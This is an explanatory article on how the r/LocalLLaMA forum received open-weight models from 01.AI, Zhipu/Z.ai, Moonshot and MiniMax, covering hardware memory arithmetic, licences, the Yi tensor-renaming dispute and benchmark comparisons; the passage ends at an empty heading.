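# How r/LocalLLaMA received the open models of Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and 01.AI (Yi)

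## The forum, and its reception of 01.AI's Yi in 2023 and 2024

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the website Reddit for people who run large language models on their own computers. Members download models, compress them to fit home hardware, compare them and retrain them for particular uses. Four Chinese companies have supplied many of the models they discuss: 01.AI, which made the Yi series; Zhipu AI, which adopted the English name Z.ai in 2025 and makes GLM; Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi; and MiniMax. All four have released models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, whether or not the company also publishes its data and training code. Yi reached the forum in November 2023, when r/LocalLLaMA was eight months old.

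### Who posts there

The forum opened in March 2023 and was named after Llama, the family of models that Meta had begun releasing that year. Its stated purpose was to discuss Llama, but *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024), which drew on posts up to January 2024, also found threads on technology policy, news, programming and the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the forum was in the top five percent of Reddit communities by size, and by April 2025 it was in the top one percent. The aggregator Tokenfeed reported, in an undated item, that the forum had more than 500,000 members and that its moderators had opened a Discord server for people who found the forum too full of jokes.

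*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes the forum as a mixture of casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. It is hard to establish more about who they are, because 99% of them attach no label to their names that might show a job or background. Reddit as a whole leans young and male. The forum's readers in the industry include the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in 2023 that its comment section was one of only two evaluations of language models he put much trust in.

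Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. They used a program to sort the posts into 56 topics, kept the 23 relevant to their questions, and picked from the threads with the most comments. One researcher then coded the selected 134 posts and 2,270 comments by theme. Busy threads tend to involve disagreement, so the sample probably overstates how much members argue. It covers the period when the forum received Yi, but ends half a year before Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025, when the view spread that Chinese labs led in open weights.

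The study separates purists from pragmatists on what "open" means. Some purists hold that a model is open source only if its maker publishes everything needed to rebuild it, including the training data. Others read the traditional software definition literally and require only that the code for running the model be open. They treat the weights like the artwork in a video game, which users may replace but nobody has to supply. Pragmatists care about what they can do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" because hardly anyone can afford to retrain it, and valued the weights far more.

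Lee and colleagues conclude that the forum judges openness mainly by usefulness, though they filed more passages under rigour about terms (58) than under pragmatism (32). Both findings can be right, since a member can insist that Llama does not deserve the name "open source" and still download it.

Members gave several reasons for running models locally:

- Control. Some complained that companies had changed a hosted model without notice and broken their work.
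- Privacy, for instance in a therapy setting where patients' words could not leave the building.
- Cheap experiments on hardware they already owned.
- Freedom from refusals. Members wanted models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and many saw safety filters as paternalism.

Members also gave concrete reasons against running models locally, including awkward installation, weaker general ability and poor coverage of languages other than English and Chinese. Cost was an argument on both sides. One member worked out that processing 8 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) had cost $20 in electricity at home, not counting the price of the machine, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another, whose calculation was mainly about the price of the machine, found that an Apple laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared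 with buying the same work from OpenAI.

### What fits on a home computer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training has adjusted. To run the model, a program must hold those numbers in memory, and the memory they need follows from a simple rule:

memory in bytes ≈ total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Companies usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory with some loss of quality. Members mostly exchange the results as GGUF files. According to the Hugging Face model page *Yi 34B*, the developers of llama.cpp, a common program for running models at home, introduced GGUF in August 2023 to replace an older format. Lee and colleagues report that members had pushed for it because format changes kept breaking their setups.

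Yi-34B has 34 billion parameters, which take up 17 GB at 4 bits each. That is less than the 24 GB of memory on the best consumer graphics cards of the time, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090.

| Model and precision | Memory for weights | Fits a 24 GB card? |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, 16 bits | 68 GB | No |
| Yi-34B, 8 bits | 34 GB | No |
| Yi-34B, 4 bits | 17 GB | Yes |
| A 70B model, 4 bits | 35 GB | No |
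| A 70B model, 2.4 bits | 21 GB | Yes, with little to spare |

Besides the weights, the program has to keep a record of the conversation in memory, and this record grows with every token. ApX's *Yi-34B*, a page from a hardware calculator, puts the record at 240 KB per token and the total at about 19 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. (It lists the weights as 15.83 GB because it counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger.) On those figures, a 24 GB card has room for about 17,000 tokens of conversation.

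To generate each token, the program has to read every parameter it uses from memory, and on home machines this usually limits speed. Yi-34B is a dense model, so it uses all 34 billion parameters every time. At 4 bits each, they take up 17 GB. An RTX 4090 reads roughly 1,000 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 59 tokens a second.

A mixture of experts (MoE) changes that calculation. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active. A mixture with the same 34 billion parameters in total but only 4 billion active still needs 17 GB, because any expert may be needed for the next token. However, the program reads only 2 GB per token, so the ceiling rises to 500 tokens a second. The gain matters most to people without a big graphics card. Ordinary computer memory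 might deliver 80 GB a second, which allows the dense model fewer than 5 tokens a second and the mixture up to 40.

### Yi arrives

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023, and within months a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud division valued it at $1 billion. On 2 November it released two base models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, trained on 3 trillion tokens of mostly English and Chinese text. A base model only continues text and needs further training to answer like an assistant. Three days later, 01.AI released versions that could take in 200,000 tokens of text at once (their context window), up from 4,000 for the originals. It released chat models on 23 November, along with its own 4-bit and 8-bit copies of them.

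The forum post announcing the chat models gave three reasons for members' interest. Yi used Llama's architecture, so existing tools would run it. It topped the open-model leaderboard on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish weights. The poster also considered 34 billion parameters an amazing size for consumer graphics cards. The arithmetic above supports that view, since Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed two such cards at 4 bits.

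Epoch AI's *Yi-34B*, a page in a database that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranks the model 5th of the 33 it tracked at the time of release. Yi-34B scored 76% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But on the combined index it only tied with an open model that Stability AI had released that July. This was a strong debut for a company less than a year old, but the model's lead was smaller than its first place on the leaderboard suggested.

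The same forum post listed one drawback, the licence. Researchers could use Yi freely, but businesses had to apply first. *Weekly event report Yi 34B chat* quotes the terms, under which commercial use was free and businesses could request permission by emailing 01.AI. The poster added that the company answered requests quickly. In May 2024, 01.AI released Yi-1.5 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use without asking permission, and it later put the original models under the same licence. The OSAI Index, which grades models on openness, lists Yi's weights as available but its base training data as undocumented, apart from a mention of the web archive Common Crawl.

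### What members made of it

Forum members often preferred fine-tunes of Yi to 01.AI's own chat model. These were copies that volunteers and small groups had trained further on their own data. They included Nous-Capybara and, from Christmas 2023, Nous Hermes 2, both from the group Nous Research; Dolphin, by the developer Eric Hartford; and Tess, built on the 200K version, which one member called fantastic as an assistant. Some members did the training at home. Lee and colleagues quote one member who was fine-tuning Yi-34B on a single 24 GB card and offered to share tips.

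HvskyAI, a forum member who was trying Capybara and Dolphin, reported that in long conversations the models began to copy passages from their earlier replies into new ones. This happened in two different quantised formats and under every setting HvskyAI tried. The thread survives in a copy on another network without Reddit's vote counts, so it is unclear how many readers agreed. One member who replied had mostly stopped using Yi models for chat because whole messages repeated once a conversation passed a certain length. Another had given up on going beyond 4,000 tokens and returned to a 70B fine-tune. A third saw almost no repetition, described the model as very sensitive to its settings, and posted a list of values that worked. A fourth had stopped the repetition by raising the temperature, which controls randomness, to 2.0, but a fifth had tried high temperatures and found that the output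 deteriorated a few messages later.

These reports come from a handful of people using different fine-tunes, programs and settings, so they don't establish whether the fault lay in Yi's base training, in the fine-tuning or in the software. They are some evidence that a 200,000-token window didn't guarantee good long chats. Few members could have filled the window anyway, since at ApX's rate the conversation record alone would take nearly 50 GB of memory, and 01.AI recommended four data-centre cards of 80 GB each. In March 2024 the company reported that extra training had raised the 200K model's score from 89.3% to 99.8% on a test of finding one planted sentence in a long document. That test measures retrieval, so a model could pass it and still repeat itself in a long role-play.

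HvskyAI went back to 70B models, compressed to 2.4 bits per parameter to fit the same 24 GB card, and thought they wrote more pleasantly and easily matched a 34B model at 4 bits. Another participant had started with high hopes for Yi's chat model but thought some 20B models were better. Yi's size was its great advantage, but even some people with the card it suited preferred other models.

### The two renamed tensors

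The best-known argument about Yi started on Hugging Face within days of the release. A model file stores its numbers in named blocks called tensors, and software finds each tensor by its name. Every layer of Llama includes tensors called "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", which hold factors that rescale the data before the layer's main steps. In Yi, the same two tensors were called "ln1" and "ln2", so a program written for Llama would fail to find them and stop.

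Hartford, posting as ehartford, thanked the Yi team for an excellent model, said its architecture was exactly Llama's apart from these two names, and asked 01.AI to change them. The request was practical, because developers had built many tools around Llama. Hartford predicted that others would republish Yi with the standard names if the company did not. One developer had already patched the program ExLlamaV2 to accept either set of names. A commenter who went through the patch found no other change to the architecture, but noted that Yi had a new vocabulary, twice the size of Llama's.

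The thread then turned to licensing. One commenter argued that Meta's Llama 2 licence covered the code for running the model as well as the weights. If 01.AI officially adopted Llama's format, Yi would therefore become a derivative of Llama and inherit Meta's conditions, including the need for Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users. Hartford answered that the licence applied to the trained weights and that nobody owns the layout of a neural network. A participant who had helped bring Llama into Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used code library, pointed out that the library's Llama code was not under Meta's licence, and that the developers had made sure of this when they wrote it. People could therefore run Yi in Llama's format without using Meta's code, which removes the main premise of the objection.

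In mid-November, Richard Lin, 01.AI's open source director, replied that Hartford was right and that the company would restore the names. Lin wrote that the team had renamed parts of the code for experiments and "kinda dropped the ball" by not switching them back before release. Hartford thanked Lin, and another participant called the issue minor.

The press treated it as a bigger issue. TechNode reported that a developer had found that Yi used exactly Llama's structure, with two names changed. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* described Yi in its headline as built on Meta's system. 01.AI told the newspaper that it had not meant to hide anything. Hartford defended the company there too, saying that models can share an architecture while their training data is completely different. An entrepreneur in Hangzhou, who asked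 not to be named, made the milder criticism that developers should credit the designs they borrow, much as researchers cite papers. That criticism still holds despite what followed, because 01.AI could have credited Llama at the outset without any disadvantage.

On 21 February 2024 the *New York Times* went further. It wrote that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that the company had built on it by training the system with new data. A reader would naturally take this to mean that 01.AI had started from Meta's finished model. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and publishes open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face thread. Its argument turns on what the word "Llama" can refer to:

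- The architecture is the plan of the network: which operations it performs, and in what order. Yi did adopt Llama 2's plan.
- The weights are the numbers that training produces within that plan. These are what make a finished model able to do anything.
- The data and the training system produce the weights. Meta had published neither.

EleutherAI also argued that the architecture Yi shared with Llama 2 was hardly Meta's own. Llama 2 differs from the original 2017 Transformer in a few components, and EleutherAI traced where each came from. A Google researcher introduced the activation function in 2020, and the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced the method of tracking word order in 2021. Several groups, including a collaboration between Chinese academics and Microsoft, had proposed the reordering that makes training more stable. A way of saving memory when the model attends to earlier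 text came from Google in 2023. All of these changes had been described in published papers. 01.AI still had to assemble a bilingual dataset and build its own training system, and EleutherAI concluded that Yi was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on Google's PaLM, whose weights nobody outside Google has.

The reply shows convincingly that the thread contains no evidence that 01.AI reused Meta's weights, but it does not prove that the company didn't reuse them. EleutherAI reports no comparison of the two models' weights, and for the dataset it relies on 01.AI's technical report, published two weeks after the newspaper article. Yi's different vocabulary does support the reply. A model stores a row of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary, so Yi's table could not simply be a copy of Llama's. Both sets of weights were public, so anyone who suspected copying could have compared them, but none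 of the accusers produced such a comparison.

### After Yi

01.AI kept releasing open weights for some months more. Yi-1.5, released in May 2024, improved at coding, mathematics and following instructions. Volunteers fine-tuned it, and Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes, in *Dolphin 2.9.1 Yi 1.5 34b*, called their version their "most spectacular outcome ever". But when a user in the Hugging Face discussion *Plans for 200K?* asked for a long-context version of Yi-1.5, a member of the team answered that none was planned. The company's computing power was going to bigger models such as Yi-Large, which was proprietary.

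In early 2025 01.AI handed most of its model-training and infrastructure staff to Alibaba, according to Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), a critical Chinese commentary. Kai-Fu Lee, the company's founder, has since explained the decision as a business calculation in an interview with Song (2026), *对话李开复*. He called base models a war of resources that was bound to end with a few winners, and said the company had asked itself how much money it would take to come first and how likely it was to succeed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, dates the concession to the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable open models had upset the market.

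01.AI now fine-tunes open-weight models and sells them with data software to businesses and governments. State-backed investors put several hundred million yuan into the company in October 2026, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). It plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027. Yi-34B is still available to download, and Epoch AI ranks it 206th of 253 models.

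## July 2025: Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the view that Chinese labs led

In April 2025, soon after 01.AI largely stopped training base models, Meta released Llama 4, and the most popular threads about it on r/LocalLLaMA were scathing. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 followed in July, and by the end of that month many people on and off the forum thought the best open-weight models came from China.

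AI News (2025), a daily newsletter that summarises threads by machine, recorded the scores and comment counts of the forum's busiest threads in these months. It recorded each thread's figures once, usually within a day or so of posting, so the final totals may be much higher.

### Disappointment with Llama 4

Llama 4 came in two sizes, Scout and Maverick, both mixtures of experts. Simon Willison's blog post *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) lists Scout at 109 billion total parameters and Maverick at 400 billion, each with 17 billion active. At 4 bits, Scout's weights take 55 GB, more than two 24 GB graphics cards can hold. Earlier Llama releases had included models that fit on a single card.

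A thread titled "Meta's Llama 4 Fell Short" had 1,791 points and 175 comments when AI News recorded it. The poster thought Meta had relied on hardware without fresh ideas, and praised DeepSeek for having some. Another thread, with 602 points and 242 comments, was about Llama 4's licence, which barred anyone based in the European Union from using the models. That poster wanted members to pay more attention to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

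Meta had also entered a special version of Llama 4 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It scored very well, but it wasn't the version Meta released. According to a forum thread in AI News, LMArena removed it, and the released version ranked 32nd.

An anonymous Chinese post made a more serious accusation, that Meta's managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. The forum thread reached 922 points. Meta denied the charge, many commenters doubted it, and AI News called it unsubstantiated. Llama 4's poor results on independent tests, such as the Aider coding benchmark, did more lasting harm to its reputation.

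### Kimi K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gave the download size as 958.52 GB and thought it might be the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot published both a base model and an instruct version trained to follow requests.

One forum thread was titled "Kimi-K2 is a DeepSeek V3 with more experts", and Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), supports that description. K2 has 384 experts per layer where DeepSeek-V3 has 256, and both use eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. Moonshot had found in small experiments that adding experts improved a model even when the number of active parameters stayed the same. Extra experts mostly take up more memory, so the design suits a company with a data centre but not a hobbyist.

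K2's licence was the standard MIT text with one added condition. Any commercial product or service that used K2, or a model derived from it, and had more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on its user interface. Willison called K2 open weights but not open source because the condition breaks the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition. Some forum commenters thought the clause might set a precedent. It didn't affect people running the model at home. Even very large companies only had to display the name, whereas Meta's Llama 2 licence had required the largest companies to ask permission. Moonshot changed the terms a year later for Kimi K3 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

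AI News' *MuonClip is all you need?* (2025) recorded three main threads about the release:

- An enthusiastic post calling it a "deepseek moment" and one of the best coding models had 306 points and 62 comments. The phrase refers to the stir over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.
- A link to the model's page on Hugging Face had 227 points and 84 comments.
- A post on its size and hardware needs had 204 points and 48 comments.

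These were respectable scores, but another post the same day scored 931. It pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI had not yet opened its Grok 3 model, although Musk had said it would.

Members who liked K2 mostly praised its coding and its use of tools. Moonshot had trained it on large numbers of simulated tasks in which a model calls programs and uses the results to choose its next step. The company reported a score of 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, which some commenters considered close to Anthropic's Claude. But one member who asked K2 for a simple interface to an image generator, about 30 to 40 lines of code, got numerous errors.

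Praise for K2's writing is better documented outside the forum. In *Kimi K2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who admired the model's vocabulary, concrete detail and lack of flattery. K2 also came first on a creative writing benchmark and on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Several of the same people complained that it made things up, and one tester found its stories accomplished but overloaded with metaphor.

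### Running a trillion parameters at home

The most common objection to K2 on the forum was that hardly anyone there could run it. One commenter said it "stretches the definition of 'local' models". Others noted that there were no GGUF files yet and that nobody knew whether llama.cpp would support it.

By the memory rule, K2 needs about 520 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A developer of Apple's MLX software ran a 4-bit version across two Mac Studios with 512 GB each, at a speed he called "actually quite usable". Forum members discussed a cheaper setup with 512 GB of ordinary memory and a single graphics card, which would hold the active parameters that K2 uses for every token. A commenter estimated these at 12 billion, which would take 6 GB at 4 bits and fit on a modest card. The computer would then read the other 20 billion active parameters, about 10 GB, from ordinary memory for each token.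 At the 80 GB a second typical of a desktop, that allows at most 8 tokens a second.

Three days after the release, Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models, put out much smaller GGUF files. The smallest was 245 GB, or under 2 bits per parameter. Users had to install a patched copy of llama.cpp, and Unsloth advised them to have at least 245 GB of combined graphics card and system memory. AI News listed the thread about the files with 219 points and 38 comments.

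People with less memory could leave most of the weights on disk and read them as needed. At this level of compression, K2 uses roughly 8 GB of weights per token, and a fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so K2 should generate a little under one token a second. A commenter in the thread *Paired with programming tools like Claude Code* on the programming forum Hacker News wrote that r/LocalLLaMA members were streaming weights from disk at about one token a second.

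Another participant there thought such demonstrations harmed the hobby, because newcomers would try the method and find it "an awful experience". At one token a second, a 750-word reply takes about a quarter of an hour. Defenders answered that some work can wait. One compared the pace to exchanging emails and accepted it for confidential questions. Another suggested queuing up coding jobs overnight, though ten hours at that speed yields only 36,000 tokens, and a coding task can easily use more. The objection seems right for everyday use, and even more so for a model advertised for long chains of tool calls.

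A commenter on Hacker News argued that K2's open weights were of some use even to people who could not run the model themselves, because several companies could host it and compete on price, and no single company could withdraw it. Customers did use the hosted versions. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* reported within days that K2 had overtaken the newly released Grok 4 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

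### GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air

Z.ai released two models on 28 July. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion total parameters and 32 billion active, and GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion total and 12 billion active. Both can answer at once or reason at length first. The licence was plain MIT, with no requirement to display a name. The release included base models and 8-bit versions, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM 4.5 Air*.

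AI News' *Muon is all you need?* (2025) listed the GLM-4.5 announcement thread at 720 points and 193 comments, more than twice the score of any K2 thread AI News had recorded. Commenters welcomed the licence and multi-token prediction. GLM-4.5 has an extra layer that guesses further ahead with little computation, and the main model then checks the guesses together in a single pass over its weights. Each correct guess saves a pass. On a home machine this saves less time than the number of skipped passes suggests, because the tokens being checked may need different experts, which the program must also read. Members could not use the feature straight away. The next day one reported that it was not yet enabled in vLLM, a program for serving models, and others were unsure whether llama.cpp would support it.

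Other threads that day discussed model sizes and the lack of GGUF files. One (134 points, 26 comments) was about a Bloomberg report that the release was imminent, and commenters hoped for models of 32 or 70 billion parameters. In another (221 points, 47 comments), people were annoyed that there were no GGUF files and that Z.ai had not arranged them with Unsloth beforehand. A volunteer was adding GLM-4.5 to llama.cpp but had never added a new model architecture before, and warned members against making GGUF files from the unfinished code. When Alibaba's Qwen team released a 30-billion-parameter model the same week, Unsloth had GGUF files for it that day.

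The poster of the last thread (106 points, 76 comments) accused Z.ai of the "worst benchmark JPEG ever published". One commenter mocked the picture and also objected that it made GLM-4.5 seem to need less memory than DeepSeek-R1. Z.ai's main GLM-4.5 files take 710 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take 671 GB at 8 bits. The commenter was right about those files, but Z.ai's own 8-bit version takes about 355 GB.

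Many of the most enthusiastic reports were about GLM-4.5-Air. The table repeats the earlier Yi calculation for the new models, again assuming ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 80 GB a second.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 520 GB | 16 GB | 5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 178 GB | 16 GB | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 GB | 8.5 GB | 9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 53 GB | 6 GB | 13 |

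Air was still too large for one graphics card, but it could run on a good laptop. Willison (2025), in *GLM-4.5*, ran a 3-bit version in 48 GB of memory on a two-and-a-half-year-old laptop and had it write a working Space Invaders game. He put the price of the cheapest Mac that could comfortably hold the 4-bit version at about $3,500. Scout had drawn complaints about its size, which was almost exactly the same as Air's, so members were evidently willing to find the memory for a model they thought was good.

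AI News on 29 July listed a thread called "I just tried GLM 4.5" with 273 points and 120 comments. A member with six RTX 3090 cards found GLM-4.5-Air as good as Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, while running twice as fast and using half the memory. Another said it had written 5,100 lines of software tests in two hours with little supervision. A third rated it above several Claude models on a private set of questions, but suspected from its phrasing that Z.ai had trained it on the output of GPT and Claude. Elsewhere, a member who tried it for fiction preferred an older GLM model with 32 billion parameters.

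Some commenters wanted independent benchmarks before calling any of these models the best, and they had reason to. In Z.ai's own technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), the larger model ranked third across 12 benchmarks and GLM-4.5-Air ranked sixth. Z.ai also claimed that GLM-4.5 beat Kimi K2 in 53.9% of 52 coding tasks, or about 28 of them. Two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance.

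### The view takes hold

On 30 July Willison (2025) wrote that it had become "undeniable" that the best available open-weight models came from Chinese labs. He still liked Mistral's models, Google's Gemma and Llama, but felt that Qwen, Moonshot and Z.ai had "positively smoked them" that month. The final version of his list of July releases had eight entries: Kimi K2, the GLM-4.5 pair and six Qwen models. The Moonshot and Z.ai models were too large for an ordinary graphics card, which could run only Alibaba's three smallest Qwen models, with 30 billion parameters each.

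Forum members said similar things, often while complaining about American companies. A thread called "its getting comical" had 973 points and 92 comments on 29 July, more than the GLM-4.5 announcement. Commenters were tired of American firms that promised open weights and then offered only paid access. One listed some recent American releases, including IBM's Granite and a small Gemma, but they were modest models. The scores suggest that American failures and Chinese models had become closely linked subjects. They don't prove that members cared more about the failures, because jokes and grievances collect votes easily on Reddit.

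The best outside evidence came from LMArena, where Kimi K2 was the top open model and fifth overall on 17 July, after more than 3,000 votes. The ranking measured which answers people preferred in short comparisons, and Meta had recently shown with Llama 4 that a company could tune a model for those preferences. On SWE-bench Verified, the companies themselves reported similar scores of 65.8% for K2 and 64.2% for GLM-4.5, which Z.ai said were close to Claude Sonnet 4's.

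The evidence that Chinese labs led was much stronger for open-weight models than for models overall. Z.ai's own tests put OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, both closed models, ahead of GLM-4.5. Mowshowitz warned readers of his K2 review not to conclude that a country had "caught up" because one of its models led on some measures. Among open models, however, Meta's latest had flopped, and no other American lab had released anything of comparable size and quality. OpenAI had been about to release an open-weight model, but hours after K2 came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it, saying that it needed more safety tests. Willison speculated that OpenAI might also have wanted to be sure of beating the Chinese models.

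### OpenAI's reply

On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. OpenAI claimed in its announcement, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025), that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini on reasoning tests and ran on a single 80 GB graphics card. The smaller one needed 16 GB. Both had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and llama.cpp supported them from the first day, which it had not done for Z.ai's and Moonshot's models.

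AI News' *They put the Open back in OpenAI!* (2025) recorded 1,124 points and 375 comments for the gpt-oss release thread, well above any of the July threads for K2 or GLM-4.5. Some members were pleasantly surprised by the quality, but other threads soon turned negative, mainly over refusals. One, titled "gpt-oss-120b is safetymaxxed", had 349 points. In another, which sarcastically thanked OpenAI for keeping everyone safe, the poster thought the model knew less and coded worse than a GLM model of similar size. By the next day a meme on the same theme had 1,444 points, though AI News found no technical discussion in it.

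One member put a set of hard programming and science questions to several models. Only GLM-4.5-Air could explain without hints a difficult point about automatic differentiation, a technique for calculating how a program's output changes with its inputs. The same member considered gpt-oss-20b the best model of its size in science and found it better than Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model at decoding scrambled text. This was one person's test, but it fits the wider results, in which gpt-oss did well at mathematics and reasoning and unevenly elsewhere. On Aider's coding test, gpt-oss-120b scored 41.8% and Kimi K2 scored 59.1%.

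But K2 is nearly nine times as large, so Air is the fairer comparison for anyone choosing a model to run at home. Air and gpt-oss-120b need about the same memory at 4 bits. OpenAI had published most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a 4-bit format, so users lost little by running it at that precision. It also reads less than half as much data per token as Air. Willison, who had declared the Chinese labs ahead six days earlier, added a note to his post calling the OpenAI models "very impressive" but left his original judgement in place.

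## August to December 2025: question sessions, MiniMax M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

After July, the companies began to answer r/LocalLLaMA members directly. In late August, Z.ai held an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) there, a scheduled Reddit thread in which guests answer members' questions. Moonshot held one in November, four days after releasing Kimi K2 Thinking. Between the two sessions, MiniMax released M2, which a well-equipped home machine could run.

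### Why Z.ai wanted attention from developers abroad

On 29 October, Zixuan Li, who managed Z.ai's overseas services, explained on the podcast ChinaTalk why the company cared what foreign developers thought. The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* reproduces the full conversation.

Li said research was the main reason for releasing weights, but gave much more detail about the commercial reasons. Many American companies will not send data to a Chinese company's API, the paid online service through which programs use a model. If the weights are public, those companies can run GLM on their own chips or rent it from an American host. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but then concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that a lab could become famous for open weights and still earn money from its API.

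Fame abroad also helped Z.ai sell at home. Li said that Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans write about models, and that Chinese businesses look at a supplier's international standing. Li told the newsletter AI Proem that open-source developers already knew the company well as THUDM, after the data mining group at Tsinghua University where it began. It adopted the name Z.ai partly because foreigners struggled to pronounce both THUDM and Zhipu.

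By Li's account, Z.ai's presence on Reddit was partly marketing. He said Z.ai's people learned from X, YouTube and Reddit every day, and the overseas business relied mainly on X and Reddit to grow. They still came across Reddit users asking what GLM was and whether it was any good. Z.ai had about 20,000 followers on X at the time, while DeepSeek had about a million. American customers brought in half of Z.ai's overseas revenue, although India had more users. Li was selling a monthly subscription for programmers and thought that winning over 5% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would be enough for a huge business.

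Open weights also had a commercial drawback, because customers kept asking what Z.ai's paid service offered that they could not get by running the free model themselves. Z.ai had to compete with other hosts of its model, so it worked on faster responses and extras such as web search.

The interview also helps explain why members had no GGUF files when GLM-4.5 came out. Z.ai usually evaluated a model and published it within hours of finishing its training. Li wanted a week to prepare hosting companies, benchmark organisations and makers of coding tools, but often had two or three hours, sometimes while those partners were asleep. The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp could hardly have added a new architecture in that time.

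Li also said GLM-4.5 had been relatively poor at role-play because Z.ai had not trained it on suitable data, so it tended to forget the long character descriptions that users wrote. Z.ai added such data for the next version, GLM-4.6. Li's account fits the report from the forum member who had preferred an older GLM model for fiction, although Li did not say whether complaints on Reddit had prompted the change.

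### MiniMax M2

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, released the open-weight model M1 in June and followed it on 27 October with M2, which it released under the MIT licence. The company also provides voice-chat and image-generation services, according to the article *Open-Weights Coding Leader*.

M2 was unusually fast for its size. Sebastian Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists 229.9 billion total parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 115 GB, about twice as much as GLM-4.5-Air's. But the computer reads only 4.9 GB for each token, so a desktop with a memory bandwidth of 80 GB a second could generate up to 16 tokens a second, compared with 13 for Air. Willison noted that M2 was small enough for a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory, and that developers using Apple's MLX software already had it working. At 8 bits the weights take up 230 GB, so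 such a machine could run the model without heavy compression.

AI News (2025) reported that M2 scored higher than any previous open-weight model on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and came fifth overall. The index combined ten tests, according to MiniMax, and M2 did best at using tools and following instructions. On some general tasks it may have trailed DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model. Its lead among open models was therefore more useful to someone who wanted a coding assistant than to someone who wanted broad knowledge. AI News also reported that by early November M2 had tied with a Claude model at the top of LMArena's web development ranking.

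M2 was also wordy, using about 120 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests. MiniMax charged $1.20 per million output tokens, 8% of the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but using more tokens for the same answer cancels part of that saving. People running M2 at home wait longer instead, because generating twice as many tokens at the same speed takes twice as long.

Testers also had to be careful about the software they used with M2. The model uses interleaved thinking, which means it writes out its reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a program, reads the result and then reasons again. Skyler Miao, MiniMax's head of engineering, warned in remarks quoted by Willison that programs must pass all the earlier reasoning back to the model at every turn. Anthropic's message format allowed this, but OpenAI's older Chat Completions format did not. A tester whose program dropped the reasoning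 could easily have blamed M2 for the result.

The r/LocalLLaMA thread that AI News picked out in the days around the release was about another Chinese model. Its title announced that Silicon Valley was moving from expensive closed models to cheaper open ones. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had said that his team had shifted much of its work to Kimi K2, because it performed better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and cost less. AI News gave the thread an activity figure of 786. (It had by then replaced separate scores and comment counts with this single number, so its autumn figures are not directly comparable with those from July.)

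Commenters were sceptical. Some thought an older 70-billion-parameter Llama could have done the same work, and others suspected that Palihapitiya had confused training a model with rewriting its instructions. One pointed to K2's poor score of 68.21% for tool calls when the chip company Groq hosted it. That score may reflect the hosting more than K2 itself. In November Moonshot reported that accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between companies running K2 Thinking, and it was publishing a tool for checking them.

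### Kimi K2 Thinking

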